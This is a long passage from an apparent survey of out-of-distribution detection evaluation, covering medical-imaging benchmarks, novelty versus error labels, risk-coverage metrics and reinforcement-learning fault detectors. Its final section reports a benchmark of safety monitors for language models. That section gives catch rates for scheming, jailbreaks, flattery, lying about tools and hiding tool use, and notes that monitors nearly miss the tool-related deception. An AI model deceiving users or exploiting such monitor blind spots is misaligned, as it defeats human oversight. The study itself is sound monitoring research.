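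*OpenMIBOOD* comes closer to the hospital's problem. It tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, in three groups based on microscope images of tumours, video frames from gallbladder operations and MRI scans of the brain. The near outliers included other types of cancer, other surgical instruments and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives some of the detectors' AUROC on near outliers, averaged over the three groups.

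| Detector | Average AUROC on near outliers |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 96.1% |
| ViM | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 78.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% |
| ASH | 57.6% |
| ODIN | 54.2% |
| Softmax baseline | 53.2% |
| Largest logit | 48.7% |

The softmax baseline does fairly well on photographs but barely beats chance here. When the classifier recognised a tool called a grasper in ID frames from the surgical videos, its average confidence was 79 percent. On frames from another operation with robotic instruments, it labelled many of the unfamiliar tools as graspers, with an average confidence of 94 percent. In such cases, a detector that relies on low confidence to flag outliers will score the unfamiliar frames as more typical than the ID frames.

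The single-layer Mahalanobis detector scored 15 points below the softmax baseline on ImageNet-OOD, but 25 points above it on the medical images. The classifiers and the outliers both differ between the two tests, so we can't tell which caused the change. But a hospital that chose a detector by the ImageNet-OOD results would have rejected one of the better ones for medical images.

The winning result, 96.1 percent, deserves some suspicion because the validation outliers used to set the layer weights came from the same near-outlier datasets as the test. In Lee and Kang's experiments, this arrangement inflated the scores of fitted detectors. The benchmark paper also warns that the detector mainly notices changes in the equipment. It separated tumour images almost perfectly when the scanner, the hospital and the species were all new, but did much worse on a new tumour type from the same scanner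 and hospital. The medical benchmark has the same shortcut as the photographs, and its top-ranked detector is the one that benefits most from that shortcut.

### The case for simple dataset pairs

Pairs such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN take little compute to test, and anyone can repeat the test. These advantages also made much of the evidence against the pairs possible. *CSI* could expose the resized images because the files were public, and Tajwar and colleagues could run 16 pairs because each one was small. The pairs also give researchers a quick way to check that their code still works after a change. But a repeatable result isn't necessarily relevant. For example, everyone who measured the smoothness score on the faulty LSUN images would have got about 95.7 percent.

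A better argument is that failure on an easy pair is informative even if success isn't. For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues released 17 "unit tests" of simple artificial images alongside NINCO, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles. A detector failed a test if it missed more than 10 percent of its images. The Mahalanobis detector and ViM, both among the better detectors for natural photographs, each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. On one modern convolutional network, both accepted every black image as ID, while the softmax baseline caught them all. A covered or broken camera produces black images, so users would want to know about this fault, and averaging over realistic photographs would not have revealed it.

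This argument holds if the outliers really are outliers. The AUROC of 0.326 for memos came from a mistake in the test, which counted memos as outliers when they weren't, and not from a failure of the detector. A black rectangle is clearly an outlier, which is a good reason to keep the easy tests very simple.

Later benchmarks have repaired some of the known faults. They include NINCO, ImageNet-OOD, the properly resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet, and a cleaned set of 2,715 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues drew from the older datasets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, tests its detector on both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. But SSB-hard, in which the audit found about 40 percent familiar images, still counts for half of OpenOOD's near average on ImageNet-1K.

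There is no comparable fix for prior exposure. Three people could confirm by eye that 5,879 images contain no ImageNet-1K objects, but they couldn't tell from the images whether a closed model had been trained on similar ones.

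## Whether a correct alarm means a novel input or a wrong output

Careful inspection can confirm that an outlier dataset contains only unfamiliar objects, but it cannot show that a detector should be looking for unfamiliar objects. The people who run a classifier may care more about whether its output is right than about where the input came from. AUROC, FPR95 and precision all require a label for each test input, and all of them can change if inputs are labeled by whether the classifier got them wrong instead of by whether they came from outside the training distribution.

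### Four photographs

Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats, and a detector gives four photographs the novelty scores below. The last three columns show three ways to label the photographs.

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Novelty score | New class? | Unusual in any way? | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | Dog | 1 | No | No | No |
| Blurred dog | Cat | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
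| Fox | Dog | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Very blurred dog | Dog | 4 | No | Yes | No |

Most OOD benchmarks use the first label. The second also covers covariate shift, which changes an image's appearance but not its correct class. The third is the error label.

With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags the fox and the very blurred dog. The fox is a correct alarm under all three labels. The very blurred dog is a correct alarm if anything unusual counts, but a false alarm under the other two labels. The detector does not flag the dog that the classifier mistook for a cat, which is a miss unless only new classes count.

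The same four scores give an AUROC of 67 percent for detecting new classes, 100 percent for detecting anything unusual, and 50 percent, no better than chance, for detecting errors. These scores are made up, but tests with ImageNet-OOD found that real detectors do respond to blur.

### The case for scoring errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a detector's purpose is to catch the classifier's mistakes, and that novelty is only a proxy for them. Researchers don't need a proxy when they know the correct labels for their test images, because they can check the classifier's output against them.

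Novelty is also hard to define when images change gradually. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10's test images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. It isn't obvious at which step the images become OOD, but each of the classifier's predictions can still be marked right or wrong.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets. They paired each with three sets of images from new classes, three of altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three of adversarial images. With two networks per pair, this made 54 tests.

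They first asked how many of the classifier's errors would be caught by a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every image from the outlier set and no others. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, it missed more than 7 percent of the errors, and every error it missed was on an ordinary image. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered and adversarial images, where it also flagged many images that the classifier had got right.

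The 7 percent depends on how common outliers are in the test. If a share $\pi$ of inputs show new classes and the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the rest, a perfect novelty detector catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

If a classifier is wrong on 6.3 percent of ordinary images and every output on a novel input counts as wrong, novel inputs account for 94 percent of its mistakes when half the inputs are novel, but less than 2 percent when one input in 1,000 is novel. So if novel inputs are rare, even a perfect novelty detector misses nearly all the mistakes.

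Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the results depended on whether a correct alarm meant a novel input or a wrong output. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't have the same lead in catching outliers. The researchers set the other detectors' thresholds to the best value for each test, so those detectors had better thresholds than a user could expect.

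The choice of label can also affect how people build a detector. If the aim is to catch errors, training images that the classifier gets wrong are poor examples of safe inputs. Leaving them out let a simple version of Outside-the-Box catch 77 percent of errors instead of 75 percent, while its precision stayed at 68 percent.

### The risk-coverage curve

Labeling outputs by whether they are wrong has its own problem, because some methods change the classifier and therefore the labels. A method may raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to detect.

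Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found a case where accuracy and AUROC ranked two methods differently. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate how much probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC for detecting errors (88.9 against 87.5 percent), but the classifier with dropout was more accurate (75.5 against 73.3 percent).

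The risk-coverage curve takes both into account. Suppose the system answers every input with a novelty score of at most $t$ and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P\big(S(X)\le t\big), \qquad \text{risk}(t) = P\big(\text{wrong answer}\mid S(X)\le t\big)$$

For the four photographs, raising the threshold one score at a time gives these points:

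| Photograph added | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 25% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Blurred dog, called a cat | 50% | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Fox, called a dog | 75% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Very blurred dog, called a dog | 100% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Joining the points with straight lines and extending the first one back to zero coverage gives an AURC of 35 percent. A detector that gave both wrong answers the highest scores would have an AURC of 15 percent. The AURC can't reach zero because at full coverage the system has to answer everything, including the fox.

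By this measure, dropout beat ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with an AURC of 6.7 percent against 7.3 percent, because its higher accuracy outweighed its slightly worse ranking.

Jaeger and colleagues used the AURC to compare methods from several fields on six ID datasets. The test inputs included corrupted images, unseen varieties of familiar classes and new classes. No method beat the softmax baseline across all these kinds of input. The table compares the baseline with the Mahalanobis detector, using a pretrained transformer with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset.

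| Test | AURC, softmax baseline | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes from SVHN | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis detector wins only two tests, both among the three with new classes, which is the kind of test OOD papers normally report. The figures in the last row are high mostly because about 76 percent of the images are house numbers, which the classifier can't label correctly, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 42 percent. The study included only a few detectors from the OOD literature, so it doesn't rule out a later one doing well on every test.

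Some of the same researchers later showed, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), that the AURC gives too much weight to mistakes with very low novelty scores. For example, suppose two detectors rank the same ten photographs from least to most novel, and the classifier got two of them wrong. One detector ranks the wrong answers first and last, and the other ranks them fifth and sixth. Both have an AUROC of 50 percent for errors, but the AURC is 34 percent for the first detector and 14 percent for the second. The first detector's AURC is higher because it averages the error rate as more answers are included, and a mistake ranked first makes that rate 100 percent for the first answer, at least half for the first two, at least a third for the first three and so on.

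Their alternative divides the number of wrong answers by all inputs, including those that the system defers. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, is 10 percent for both detectors. It depends only on the classifier's accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for errors:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method had scored better on AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking, because the rival made a few confident mistakes. The images behind such mistakes were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so a small number of bad labels may have decided the comparison. This makes the exact order of methods in the earlier study less certain. For a system with one fixed threshold, Traub and colleagues still consider the ordinary risk the right figure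 to report, since it measures how likely a patient's accepted diagnosis is to be wrong.

### The case for scoring novelty

Error labels need a right answer, which doesn't always exist. Jaeger and colleagues accept that outlier labels suit problems with no classification task, such as looking for anything odd in a stream of unlabelled data. For the fox, researchers can declare every answer wrong. That is harder to do for a system that writes whole radiology reports, because a report may be mostly right. The readers in Bennett and colleagues' study disagreed even about which liver outlines had failed. When an agent acts over many steps, a single action may be neither right nor wrong, so researchers can score the agent's return instead.

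A classifier may also be right by luck. Suppose 100 photographs of dogs are so blurred that the classifier is guessing, and it gets 50 right. A detector that flags all 100 has 50 false alarms under error labels, although deferring on every photograph was sensible. No detector could do better, because nothing in the photographs distinguishes the lucky guesses from the wrong ones. Lucky guesses make a good detector look worse than it is, but they matter less when comparing detectors on one classifier, since all the detectors are scored on the same guesses.

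Before a hospital starts using a model, it can measure how often the model is wrong on ordinary scans and decide whether that is acceptable. It can't do the same for kinds of scan that nobody has thought of. A detector that catches only novel scans may leave most mistakes in place, but the hospital already knew how often to expect those. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the expected-cost rule from Franc and colleagues has a term for each kind.

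Novelty labels are also easier to reuse. If an outlier is any input whose class is not among the training labels, a fox is an outlier for every dog-and-cat classifier, while error labels can change whenever someone retrains the model.

When Jaeger and colleagues measure how well a method detects new classes, they make a concession to novelty labels by leaving out the ordinary images that the classifier got wrong. Under novelty labels, flagging those images would count as a false alarm, even though it prevents an error. Counting them as errors to catch would make the test less specific to new classes. The new-class rows in the table above exclude these images.

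Besides the usual definition by new classes, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) suggests that a detector should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The owner of a dog-and-cat classifier would then have to decide whether it should handle blurred dogs. Flagging a blurred dog that the classifier recognises is a false alarm if it should handle them, and a correct alarm if it shouldn't.

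### Do detectors answer the question that novelty labels ask?

Most detectors in this literature get their scores from a classifier trained only on ID classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue that these scores can't reliably identify novel inputs. Some detectors measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which class to choose. Neither is the same as measuring whether the image comes from another distribution.

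Their simplest demonstration used a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It was about 95 percent accurate, but it had never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When dogs were the outliers, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7 percent.

A second experiment estimated how much of the problem lies in the features. The researchers trained a linear classifier, with labels, to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of outliers. A real detector has no such labels, so they treat the result as a ceiling. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the ceiling for ImageNet-OOD was below 95 percent. They call the remaining gap irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better.

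Real detectors fell well short of the ceiling, largely because they also used features that were irrelevant to the outliers being tested. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those combinations requires access to the outliers, and the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

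Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them even though they are ID. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. They also did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but this is weaker evidence because some of those images show zebras, which are an ID class.

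How serious these failures are depends partly on whether the labels mark novel inputs or wrong outputs. Accepting a dog that the classifier calls a cat is a miss under both kinds of label. Flagging a photograph with several objects is a false alarm under novelty labels, but it may prevent a mistake. In another of their experiments, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, scores based on the model's uncertainty missed more than 95 percent of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI asks for the same three judgements, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly, in which case accepting them was right under error labels.

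The conflict between the two aims can also affect training. When Yucen Lily Li and colleagues used outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier got better at detecting most new classes but lost more than 10 points of accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A test that scored only novelty detection would miss that loss. Li and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a model that handles images from another hospital than one that only flags them.

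Balachandran's short published response adds to the argument more than it disputes it. The leaked memos were a fault that could be removed from one benchmark, while Yucen Lily Li and colleagues describe a limit that would remain on a clean benchmark. Balachandran also says that both studies found a similar gap between ordinary detectors and a classifier that has seen the outliers.

The limit applies to detectors that see only ID data. They can still be useful, since several have a high AUROC on some outliers, but the limit means nobody can count on the same result with another kind of outlier. One possible remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". In the paper's test, an extra class containing cups and skyscrapers worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which resembled porcupines, one of the ID classes, more than anything in the extra class.

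### Novelty detection as a test of uncertainty estimates

Researchers also use OOD benchmarks to test how well a model estimates its own uncertainty. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model hasn't learned. They assume that a good epistemic estimate should be high for novel inputs, because the model has learned little about them.

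Yucen Lily Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty about the known classes shrinks as training data grow. With unlimited photographs of dogs and cats, this uncertainty would vanish, even though a fox would still be a novel input. In a small experiment with three classes, a detector based on this uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the assumption more directly. They point out that many common epistemic estimates are estimates of regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid:

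$$\text{expected error} = \text{unavoidable error} + \text{regret}$$

Suppose 30 of 50 people label a blurred photograph a dog and 20 label it a cat. If their votes reflect the true probabilities, a model that answers "dog" has an expected error of 40 percent. No model could do better, so its regret is zero. A model that answers "cat" has an expected error of 60 percent and a regret of 20 points. With a single label per photograph, the first model would be marked right or wrong depending on who gave the label, so repeated labels also make error labels depend less on chance.

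The best score for finding regret is regret itself, while the best score for OOD detection is the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the model's predictions. An estimate that works very well for one purpose could therefore work poorly for the other.

To see whether this happens in practice, they ranked 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by regret correlated only weakly with the ranking by near-OOD detection (0.18) and hardly at all with the ranking by far-OOD detection (0.04). Chance differences between training runs can't explain this, since the regret rankings from two runs were almost identical (0.93).

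The ranking by risk and coverage agreed much better with the ranking by regret, with a correlation of 0.96. This agreement depends on regret being high for the same images as total error, and on one dataset of tree photographs the correlation was only 0.25.

The mismatch with OOD detection was also smaller on other datasets. Across eight other image datasets, the median correlation between regret and OOD detection was 0.21 after excluding three with unstable rankings. On photographs of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlation was 0.64 for near outliers and 0.47 for far ones. Even on CIFAR-10H, it rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 when the loss was measured in other ways.

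Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. A good AUROC on an OOD benchmark is weak evidence that the estimate will find a model's avoidable mistakes on ordinary inputs. The comparison doesn't cover mistakes on novel inputs, because the regret scores come only from images of the known classes. If those classes are "dog" and "cat", regret can't be calculated for a photograph of a fox, because no mixture of "dog" and "cat" votes is correct.

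## Testing detectors on agents that act over time

So far we have treated each input separately, but an agent's inputs come in sequence, and what it does at one step affects what it meets at the next. Suppose the hospital's agent looks up a patient's earlier scans, drafts the report, files it and books any follow-up. If it misreads a child's scan early on, it may spend the rest of the case looking up adult diseases, and those later inputs are unusual only because of its mistake. An alarm raised after the agent has filed the report comes too late, however high the novelty score.

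Researchers mostly study such sequences in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually in a simulation. One run from start to finish is called an episode, and the total reward collected during it is called the return.

### False alarms over a whole episode

A detector that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If its false-alarm rate is $a$ per step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in an ordinary episode of $n$ steps is

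$$1-(1-a)^n$$

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step is practically certain to raise a false alarm in an ordinary episode of 500 steps, and will raise 25 on average. To raise a false alarm in only 1 percent of ordinary episodes, it would need a rate of about 0.002 percent per step, or one in 50,000.

Real steps are not independent, because each one usually resembles the step before. In a crude model of this, the novelty score stays the same for a while and then changes to a new, independent value.

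| How long each score lasts | Ordinary episodes with a false alarm, at 5% per step | Per-step rate needed for 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | nearly 100% | 0.002% |
| 10 steps | 92% | 0.02% |
| 50 steps | 40% | 0.1% |
| 500 steps | 5% | 1% |

The average number of falsely flagged steps is 25 in every row. Correlation only concentrates them in fewer episodes, which helps if the first alarm stops the agent.

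A false-alarm rate of 0.002 percent per step keeps the rate per case at or below 1 percent however correlated the steps are, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the 500 steps. But this may be far stricter than necessary, and a stricter threshold makes the detector miss more out-of-distribution inputs. The hospital can instead record the highest score in each ordinary case and set the threshold from those maxima, as it would from the scores of separate scans. The maxima already reflect the correlation between steps. By the earlier formula, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per case requires at least 99 ordinary cases.

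A detector's misses can be correlated too, since a fault that looks ordinary at one step will probably look ordinary at the next. Repeated checks may therefore not make up for a weak detector. If the steps were independent, a detector with a 3 percent chance of catching a novel situation at each step would take about 33 steps on average to catch it.

### From altered physics to correlated noise

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) built an early test from three standard simulations. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in Pendulum it swings a pole upright, and in Pong it plays a video game from images of the screen. They changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in Cartpole and Pendulum, and added noise, blur or coarse pixels to the images in Pong. Cartpole had 90 altered versions, with values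 from a tenth to ten times the usual ones. They tested detectors on the versions in which the trained agent failed.

For each detector, they reported the best results across those versions, so a user should expect lower scores. An ensemble, which trains several copies of the agent's network and measures how much they disagree, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on Cartpole with a pole four times the usual length, but only 0.833 with ten times the usual gravity. On Pendulum, no detector exceeded 0.727 on any version. The physics was already altered when each episode began, so the test couldn't measure how quickly a detector flags a change.

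*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes two other benchmarks. In 2021, Danesh and Fern simulated sensors that shut down, drift or lose their calibration, as well as wind and altered gravity. In 2023, Haider and colleagues changed the agent's actions, its body mass and the forces on it. They also introduced PEDM, a detector that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. A large prediction error gives a high novelty score.

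Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that these benchmarks used either noise that was independent at every step or a fixed change such as different gravity. A smudge on a robot's camera does neither, because it distorts one image after another in a similar way. They therefore generated noise that carries over from step to step:

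$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise, and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous noise remains. In another version, the noise depends on its value two steps earlier. The noise is added either to the agent's observations or to the state of the simulation.

The agent had already trained with uncorrelated noise, and the only anomaly was that the noise became correlated at a random step. The noise didn't get stronger, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing it. PEDM did little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for noise in the observations and 0.57 for noise in the state.

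Nasvytis and colleagues proposed a detector called DEXTER, which calculates hundreds of statistics for each sensor reading over a window of the last ten steps. It then repeatedly splits the training data at random and gives a high score to any window that ends up alone after few splits. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 28 of the 30 tests with correlated noise in observations or states. But on the older benchmark from Haider's group, PEDM did better in nine of the ten tests with severe faults.

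DEEDEE, the detector from Aljaafari and colleagues, replaces DEXTER's statistics with the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the other nine. It matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and trained in about two seconds instead of 20 minutes. Neither statistic measures timing, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the method still works. Part of the reason is probably that correlation makes the averages more spread out. The average of ten independent noise values has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single value. If $\phi$ is 0.95, neighbouring values barely cancel and the factor is 0.92, so the averages are almost three times as spread out even though the noise is no stronger.

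### From scores to an alarm

A version called DEXTER+C adds up the evidence from many steps. If $A_t$ is the novelty score at step $t$ and $\bar A$ the average score in ordinary episodes, it calculates

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the ordinary average is 0.5 and a fault raises every score to 0.6. No single score may look odd, but the sum grows by 0.1 per step and passes a threshold of 1 at the eleventh.

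Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold using the whole-episode approach described above. They take the highest value that the sum reaches in each held-out ordinary episode and choose a level that only 1 percent of episodes exceed. However, the printed algorithm has a slip, because it lets the sum used to set the threshold fall below zero, while the running detector resets its sum to zero whenever it would go negative. The detector's sum is therefore never lower and often higher, so the real false-alarm rate could exceed 1 percent if the code follows the printed version.

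They also measured detection time, which is the number of steps until the alarm, or the maximum episode length if no alarm came. Detection time can rank detectors in the opposite order from AUROC. In one test, a severe fault applied an unexpected force to a simulated robot arm called Reacher. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 and DEXTER had 0.69. But with the cumulative sum added to both, PEDM took 201 steps on average, which means it almost never raised an alarm, and DEXTER took 55.

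### Comparing scores at the same time step

Nasvytis et al. and Aljaafari et al. both label the steps before a fault as ordinary and the steps after it as anomalous, so the anomalous steps always come later in the episode. Because many episodes change over time even when nothing breaks, a detector can get a good AUROC by telling late steps from early ones.

The DEEDEE results for Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object, are weak evidence of this. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of ten tests, whether the fault was minor or severe and whether it affected the agent's actions or its body mass. The results could be this uniform because all these faults look alike to the detector, or because it mostly recognised late steps. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the second explanation.

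*OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, controls for the time step. It uses LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft by choosing among four engine commands, based on eight readings such as position, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine anomalies. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and every anomaly began at step 166.

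Each faulty flight has a matching flight recorded with the same random seed and no fault. The AUROC compares scores after step 166 in the faulty flight with scores from the same steps in the fault-free one, so a detector doesn't get a better result just because its scores change over time.

The Lyapunov detector, which looks for flights that start to diverge from similar ordinary flights, had an AUROC of 0.901 in the usual before-and-after comparison. With the same-time control, its AUROC was 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers also ran it on flights with no fault and labelled everything after step 166 as anomalous. It still scored 0.812. Five other detectors, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on this no-fault test. With the same-time control, PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874, which was still the highest of the eight detectors.

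| Detector | What raises its score | Same-time AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | A next state unlike the predicted ones | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over recent steps | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | A state where ordinary states are rare | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Prediction models that disagree | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | An input it can't compress and restore well | 0.705 | 130 |
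| Mahalanobis | Distance from the average, relative to normal variation | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Growing distance from similar ordinary flights | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | A lasting deviation from the average | 0.495 | 146 |

The averages hide large differences between anomalies. The next table gives the best detector's AUROC for each anomaly and how long that detector took to raise an alarm.

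| Anomaly | What happens | Best AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State noise | Random errors in all readings | 0.999 | 0 |
| Dropout | Readings randomly become zero | 0.998 | 1 |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in shuffled order | 0.999 | 0 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | 0.997 | 0 |
| Observation delay | Readings are up to ten steps old | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | The craft tends to repeat one engine command | 0.919 | 45 |
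| Dynamics scaling | Every movement is too large | 0.927 | 297 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements are too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 |
| Gradual drift | Movements slowly become too large | 0.869 | 326 |

The first five anomalies are edits to the recording of a finished flight. The agent never saw the faulty readings, so they couldn't affect how it flew, as real sensor noise would. All four nearly perfect results come from edited recordings, and the tests in which the agent had to fly with the fault were harder.

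The same-time control has a limit in those live tests. Once a fault changes the flight, the two craft may be in different situations at the same step, with one still hovering and the other already on the ground. The AUROC then measures how visible the fault's consequences are. Kernel density had no information about whether the engines had carried out their commands, but it did best on the stuck actuator because the craft ended up in unusual states. Detecting the consequences is enough for a user who only needs to know that something has gone wrong, as long as the craft can still be saved.

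### How late is the alarm?

PEDM ranked anomalies best but took an average of 272 of the 334 remaining steps to raise an alarm. That average counts a flight without an alarm as 334, so it isn't a typical waiting time. If PEDM raised every alarm immediately, an average of 272 would mean that it raised none in 81 percent of flights. For action-conditioned dynamics, the average was exactly 334, so none of the 20 flights had an alarm.

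PEDM was slower mainly because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out ordinary step, while most other detectors used a high percentile of ordinary scores. A looser threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms. The delays in the table therefore depend on the threshold as well as the detector. A fairer comparison would first set every detector to the same rate of false alarms per ordinary flight. Otherwise, a detector that raises alarms constantly gets the shortest delay. On action-conditioned dynamics, the cumulative sum was the fastest detector, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

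Results also depend on how bad the fault is. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when every movement was 2.2 times its proper size, and 0.608 at 1.15 times.

One small simulation is enough to show that before-and-after AUROC can give a detector a high score for tracking elapsed time, and that the detector with the best ranking can be the slowest to raise an alarm. But the results are too narrow to guide the choice of a detector for another system, because the experiment had only one trained agent, eight readings and faults the researchers designed themselves. Kernel density estimation, for instance, gets much harder with more dimensions, so its third place here is weak evidence of how it would perform on a robot with cameras.

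### Monitors for language models

For language-model agents, a novel situation may be an unfamiliar kind of request or misbehaviour. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether OOD detectors help to catch unfamiliar misbehaviour. They started from a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new kind. For their benchmark, MOOD, Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on a dataset that left out seven kinds of failure, and tested it on those.

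They combined the guard model with two novelty scores. One was perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. The other was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features from those of safe training conversations. The combined score was

$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}$$

The chosen $\lambda$ was the largest that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the seven test sets didn't influence the choice. The threshold flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors built on the open model Gemma 2 9B.

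| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
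| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 45.7% |

Over the seven unfamiliar kinds, the average rises from 31.3 to 39.2 percent, with nearly all of the gain in the first four rows. The three rows on tools and code, which are closest to an agent's work, hardly change. Feng and colleagues attribute part of this to the fact that only a few words in a deceptive tool call are unusual, and perplexity averages them over the whole conversation. Adding novelty scores was still an efficient way to improve the monitor. In another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version with both scores caught 36.7 percent on average, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

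The 1 percent false-alarm rate applies only to familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis score added, it flagged 98.4 percent. These alarms count as correct if the benchmark labels novelty, but they are false alarms for someone who wants to catch misbehaviour. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the rate to 7.6 percent without changing average detection. Developers could do this for each harmless novelty they discover, but someone first has to review the alarms. Adding perplexity instead of the Mahalanobis score raised average detection to 43.1 percent and flagged only 10.9 percent of the Swahili conversations.

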